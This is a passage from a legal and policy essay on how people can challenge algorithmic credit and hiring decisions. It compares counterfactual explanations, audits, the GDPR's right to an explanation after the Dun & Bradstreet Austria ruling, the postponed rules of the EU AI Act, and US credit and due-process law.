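Huang and Grote do not claim their list is complete. A model can also predict the wrong thing, for example when a health service uses patients' past costs as a measure of how ill they are. Huang and Grote class this as a question about whether anyone should use the model at all. The table adds it to their other cases and lists what an auditor with access to the model and its records could find in each.

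| What went wrong | Would a counterfactual reveal it to the person? | Could an auditor find it? |
|---|---|---|
| A forbidden fact changed the result | Yes, if she receives the one that changes that fact | Yes, by changing the fact and rerunning the model |
| Another fact stood in for a forbidden one | Only with further evidence, as in Behm's case | Often, if she knows who belongs to the group |
| The pattern does not fit the person | Yes, if it mentions the pattern and he knows why it fails | Rarely, unless many people share the exception |
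| One person's record is wrong | By luck | Only if she samples that record |
| The formula is wrong | By luck | Yes, by redoing the calculation |
| The model predicts the wrong thing | No | Yes, by comparing the target with the purpose |

The faults an auditor finds easily tend to affect many people in the same way, while those she misses often affect a single person, who may be the only one with the facts needed to spot them.

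An audit can also help decide how much an organisation should tell people. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) proposes requiring an organisation to disclose more if its system makes far more mistakes about one social group than another, or if the mistakes mostly run in one direction, unless it can justify the pattern. Regulators could ask for error rates first, because these rates reveal no trade secrets and do not help anyone cheat.

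Under a rule like this, a lender that was wrong about 40% of applicants with thin credit files and 3.5% of everyone else would have to explain the difference, particularly if most of the people with thin files were recent immigrants. The rule would not help Yaojun, whose problem does not appear in any error rate.

### A limited number of questions

Huang and Grote would let people affected by a decision put their own questions to the model. Behm could ask what would have happened with a better test score, and then if he were of another race. The employer could no longer pick whichever counterfactual explanation suited it. Behm could also use what only he knew, such as his diagnosis and his record in earlier jobs.

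They would limit the number of questions because people can use the answers to copy the model. An applicant could find the lender's income limit to the nearest $1,000, anywhere up to $128,000, in seven questions by entering no debts and adjusting the income to halve the remaining range each time. Finding a debt limit in a range of the same size would take seven more. A cap of five questions per applicant would stop one person from finding both limits, but not three who shared their answers. Larger models take far more questions to copy, though answers can also reveal information about the people in the training data.

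People who can ask only a few questions have to choose them well. Huang and Grote compare the applicant to a patient with an unexplained headache, who knows his own life but not which part of it matters to the doctor. They therefore want case workers, an idea they take from Vredenburgh, to suggest questions and help people use the answers. Behm might never have thought to ask about the personality test, but a case worker who had handled similar complaints could have suggested starting with it. Applicants could also receive a short description of the model that lists the facts it relies on most.

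The proposal suits complaints about forbidden facts and unsuitable patterns, where the right question produces evidence that the person can take to a reviewer. It is less useful for O'Brien, who could ask the model about many different incomes without discovering that the lender had recorded her as bankrupt. A copy of her record would show her that immediately. Huang and Grote leave open how much this should cost. They also concede that people who are already well off may be better at using such answers to improve their results, which could widen inequalities.

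### The right to an explanation in EU data protection law

European law already gives people some of what they need to challenge an automated decision. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents or if the law authorises them with suitable safeguards. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

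Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. Scholars long disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. Górski notes that the GDPR mentions an explanation only in its introductory recitals, and that courts in Amsterdam and Austria required companies to disclose only how much weight their systems gave each factor in general.

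*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided by the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, began when a mobile operator refused a €10-a-month phone contract to a woman known as CK after an automated assessment found that she was not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet, the company that had assessed her, to explain the logic involved. The company argued that this was a trade secret, but lost in 2019. The city of Vienna then refused to enforce the ruling, saying the company had already told CK enough.

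The company had told CK that it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic facts. The information she received, including a score, suggested that her credit was very good, although the operator had turned her down as a bad risk. A court in Vienna appointed an expert, who said that CK needed her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. He also wanted the company to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule over a year, so that she could check whether its account was true.

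The Court of Justice held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a genuine right to an explanation. CK was entitled to know the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, in a form she could understand. The judges linked this right to Article 22, reasoning that people cannot properly contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. They also held that a company must explain its system even if the system is complicated.

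Handing over a formula or describing every step in detail would not satisfy this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The judgment thus protects people from disclosure that is complete but useless. Even with the lender's simple points score, an applicant who received only "2 × income − 3 × debt" would learn nothing unless she also knew the pass mark, the units and the figures entered for her. With a neural network, she would receive thousands of numbers.

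The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. That is a counterfactual explanation, and Huang and Grote's cases show its limits. Dun & Bradstreet would choose which changes to mention, and CK might not learn about the one that mattered. But she can also use other parts of Article 15 to obtain the personal data that the company holds about her, including the credit profile it produced, and check that they are correct. With the same right, O'Brien could find out about her supposed bankruptcy, and Aisha could find her miscalculated ratio.

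CK would still have trouble finding out whether the explanation was true. The Vienna court pointed out that her right would be worthless if a company could give her false information. The expert wanted her to have other people's scores, but the Court of Justice did not give her them. When a company says that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The Court of Justice also ruled out an Austrian law that normally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret.

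This is a sensible compromise, because an authority can compare the explanation with the real system and CK can't. But it depends on someone bringing a dispute. More than five years passed between CK's victory in an Austrian court and this judgment, and few people would fight that long over €10 a month. Cryptographic proofs could let applicants check for themselves that a company had followed a fixed rule, but the judgment does not require such proofs.

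### The AI Act and its postponement

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, relies much more on assurance. Most of its duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring and CV-sorting software as examples. Providers, the companies that develop these systems, must manage risks throughout a system's life, check their data for bias, test the system's accuracy and keep technical documentation. Before putting a system on the market, they must also complete a conformity assessment to establish that it meets the requirements. Providers carry out this assessment themselves for most of the uses listed in Annex III, including credit scoring and recruitment. Outside bodies are involved mainly for biometric systems, such as face recognition.

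Article 86 adds a right to an action-level explanation. Someone who suffers a significant adverse decision based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III can ask the deployer, the organisation using the system, to explain what part the system played and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, the right also covers decisions that are not fully automated. For example, a recruiter who read a CV-scoring system's output before rejecting someone would still have to explain the rejection if asked.

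The EU postponed much of this before it took effect. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the main rules on Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, the postponed sections contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, the requirements for those systems, and the obligations of providers and other operators. They therefore include risk management, testing and conformity assessment.

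Article 86 still applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date, because it is in a different chapter from the postponed provisions and the new regulation does not amend it. On paper, people have therefore had this right to an explanation since August, although the assurance that should accompany it is still a year away.

In practice the right may cover few decisions. It applies to decisions based on high-risk systems, and the provisions that classify systems as high-risk have been postponed. The amended Article 111 also exempts operators of high-risk systems that are already on the market before the high-risk rules apply, unless their design later changes significantly. Read literally, this exemption would put most current systems outside Article 86 as well, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A court might decide that the list in Annex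 III is clear enough to identify a high-risk system without the postponed rules. Until one does, a rejected job applicant in Europe would be safer relying on the GDPR.

The Act requires providers to give deployers the information they need to interpret a system's output, but this duty is also postponed. This could make it difficult for an employer to comply now, because it might owe an applicant an explanation before its supplier has to help it give one.

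Since July 2026, Article 4a has made bias audits easier in the European Union. It lets providers and deployers process sensitive data, such as people's health or ethnic background, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. An employer could use it to check whether a personality test rejects people with bipolar disorder more often than others. The employer would have to protect the data and later delete it. The article allows deployers to look for bias but doesn't require them to.

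### Whether credit law should require a justification

Górski points out that, in any case, Article 86 does not cover credit scoring, because it applies only where no other EU law provides the same right, and the revised Consumer Credit Directive provides it for credit. Member states were due to apply that directive from 20 November 2026. When a lender's assessment involves automated processing of personal data, Article 18(8) of the directive entitles the applicant to a clear and comprehensible explanation, including the logic and risks of the processing and its significance and effects on the decision. The processing only has to be "involved", so a lender cannot avoid the duty by having an employee sign the refusal.

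The directive does not define "logic", "significance" or "effects", so a lender might comply by saying only that it used AI, or by sending a list of SHAP values. Górski calls this a "regulatory fiction", because the lender meets the requirement and the applicant learns nothing she can use. He cites research in which lawyers saw passages of text that an explanation method had marked as important. The lawyers did not know how to interpret the passages, because they were used to facts, evidence and arguments.

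He therefore argues that "explanation" in the directive should include a legal justification like the one people expect from a judge. The directive requires a lender to explain the significance and effects of its processing, which in his reading means more than describing a calculation. He also compares a bank that buys scores from an agency to a court that hears an expert. Polish courts rarely depart from expert opinions, but a judge cannot justify a ruling just by saying that the expert decided the matter.

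This standard is attractive for applicants because someone refused over a $10,000 debt limit could learn why the lender thinks the limit is necessary and proportionate for a loan of that size, and dispute it. She could base her challenge on the directive, which requires lenders to use relevant and accurate information about a person's finances.

As with the unpaid phone bill, a lender could write a good justification that had nothing to do with the refusal. Górski is working towards having language models draft the justifications, with a layer of logical rules to keep them accurate. Such a model could produce a persuasive legal argument for almost any refusal, including O'Brien's. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* suggests a limit, since the GDPR requires an account of the principles actually applied. Lenders could both explain and justify a refusal by defending the rule that decided it. That would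 be difficult for a lender whose model nobody can read, which gives it a reason to choose a simpler model.

### Reasons and model checks in the United States

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required American lenders that refuse an applicant to give her specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The duty applies whether a person or a machine made the decision. Regulation B, which implements the Act, does not let the lender say only that she failed to reach a qualifying score.

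The reasons can still contain very little detail. The regulation's official commentary has long allowed a lender to write "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short or why it matters. It also advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

For lenders that use scores, the commentary has accepted two ways of picking the reasons. A lender can list the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or below the average for all applicants. The main reason can depend on which group the lender uses. On the lender's points score, the refused applicant gets 6 points for her income and loses 6 for her debts. If people who only just pass average 11 points for income and lose 3 for debts, she is 5 points behind them on income and 3 behind on debts, so income is the main reason. If all applicants average 8 points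 for income and lose 1.5 for debts, she is 2 points behind on income and 4.5 behind on debts, so debts are the main reason. With two factors the letter can mention both, but with thirty the choice of group may determine which ones it mentions. SHAP explanations can likewise change with the choice of baseline.

Under another law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, someone whom a lender refuses because of a credit report can get a free copy of the report and dispute mistakes in it. The report would not reveal an error the lender had introduced itself, such as the false bankruptcy in O'Brien's case, but a letter giving bankruptcy as the reason for the refusal would.

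Banking regulators handle the reliability of the model separately. In guidance issued in 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency told banks to examine whether a model's design was sound, monitor it in use and compare its predictions with what happened. They also wanted "effective challenge", meaning criticism from informed people inside or outside the bank who were independent enough to be objective. The applicant has no part in this challenge. She does not see the bank's validation report, and the regulator does not review her refusal.

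American credit law, like the European rules, entitles individuals to reasons and supervisors to evidence about the model. This arrangement makes sense as long as individuals and supervisors can share information. If a hundred people with apostrophes in their names complained about the same false bankruptcy, a supervisor who saw the complaints could find the bug in a day.

### Judging a procedure by most of its cases

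When an American public agency makes the decision, the constitution also requires due process. The Supreme Court set out how much process is due in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), and its approach is close to assurance. George Eldridge had lost his disability benefits after officials concluded from medical reports that he was no longer disabled. He could get a full hearing later, with back pay if he won, but he argued that the constitution entitled him to one before the payments stopped.

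The Court weighed his interest in the benefits, the risk of error and how far an earlier hearing would reduce it, and the cost to the government, and ruled against him. It said that due process depends on the risk of error "as applied to the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". Most disability decisions relied on medical reports that a written procedure could handle well, so the Court concluded that an earlier hearing was not worth its cost.

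The same reasoning could count for or against explanations, depending on their cost. Suppose an agency refuses 10,000 people a year, and explaining every refusal would expose 100 mistakes that each cost someone $2,000. At $5 per explanation, the agency would spend $50,000 to prevent $200,000 of harm. At $50, it would spend $500,000 to prevent the same harm, so the reasoning would count against explanations, even though those 100 people would still lose money they were owed.

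The parties in Eldridge's own case disagreed about the error rate. Their figures for how often officials' decisions were later reversed ran from 3.3% of all decisions to 58.6% of those that claimants appealed after an internal review. This is the reference class problem again. The Court remarked that bare statistics rarely give a satisfactory measure of fairness.

The Court relied on procedural safeguards as well as statistics when it decided that an earlier hearing was unnecessary. Before stopping anyone's benefits, the agency told the recipient its tentative conclusion and the reasons for it, summarised the evidence and let him reply in writing. His representative could see everything in the file. An agency that replaced its officials with an unexplained model could not simply cite the case in its defence, because it would have removed some of these safeguards.

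### An audit duty with no individual right

Some newer laws deal only with the system. In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require annual independent audits of large developers of frontier models, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028.

This is a reasonable choice for the dangers that most worry lawmakers about these models, such as help with a cyberattack on a power grid. The victims would have no decision letter to contest, and an explanation afterwards would come too late. An audit also gives the public better evidence of safety than the developer's own account.

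But banks and employers use the same models for ordinary decisions. If a lender in Illinois had a frontier model read loan applications, an audit of the developer would not normally examine how the lender had set up the model or whom it refused. A refused applicant would depend on federal credit law to learn the lender's reasons. The lender might take those reasons from the model's written reasoning, but it would have to test for itself whether they had produced the refusal.
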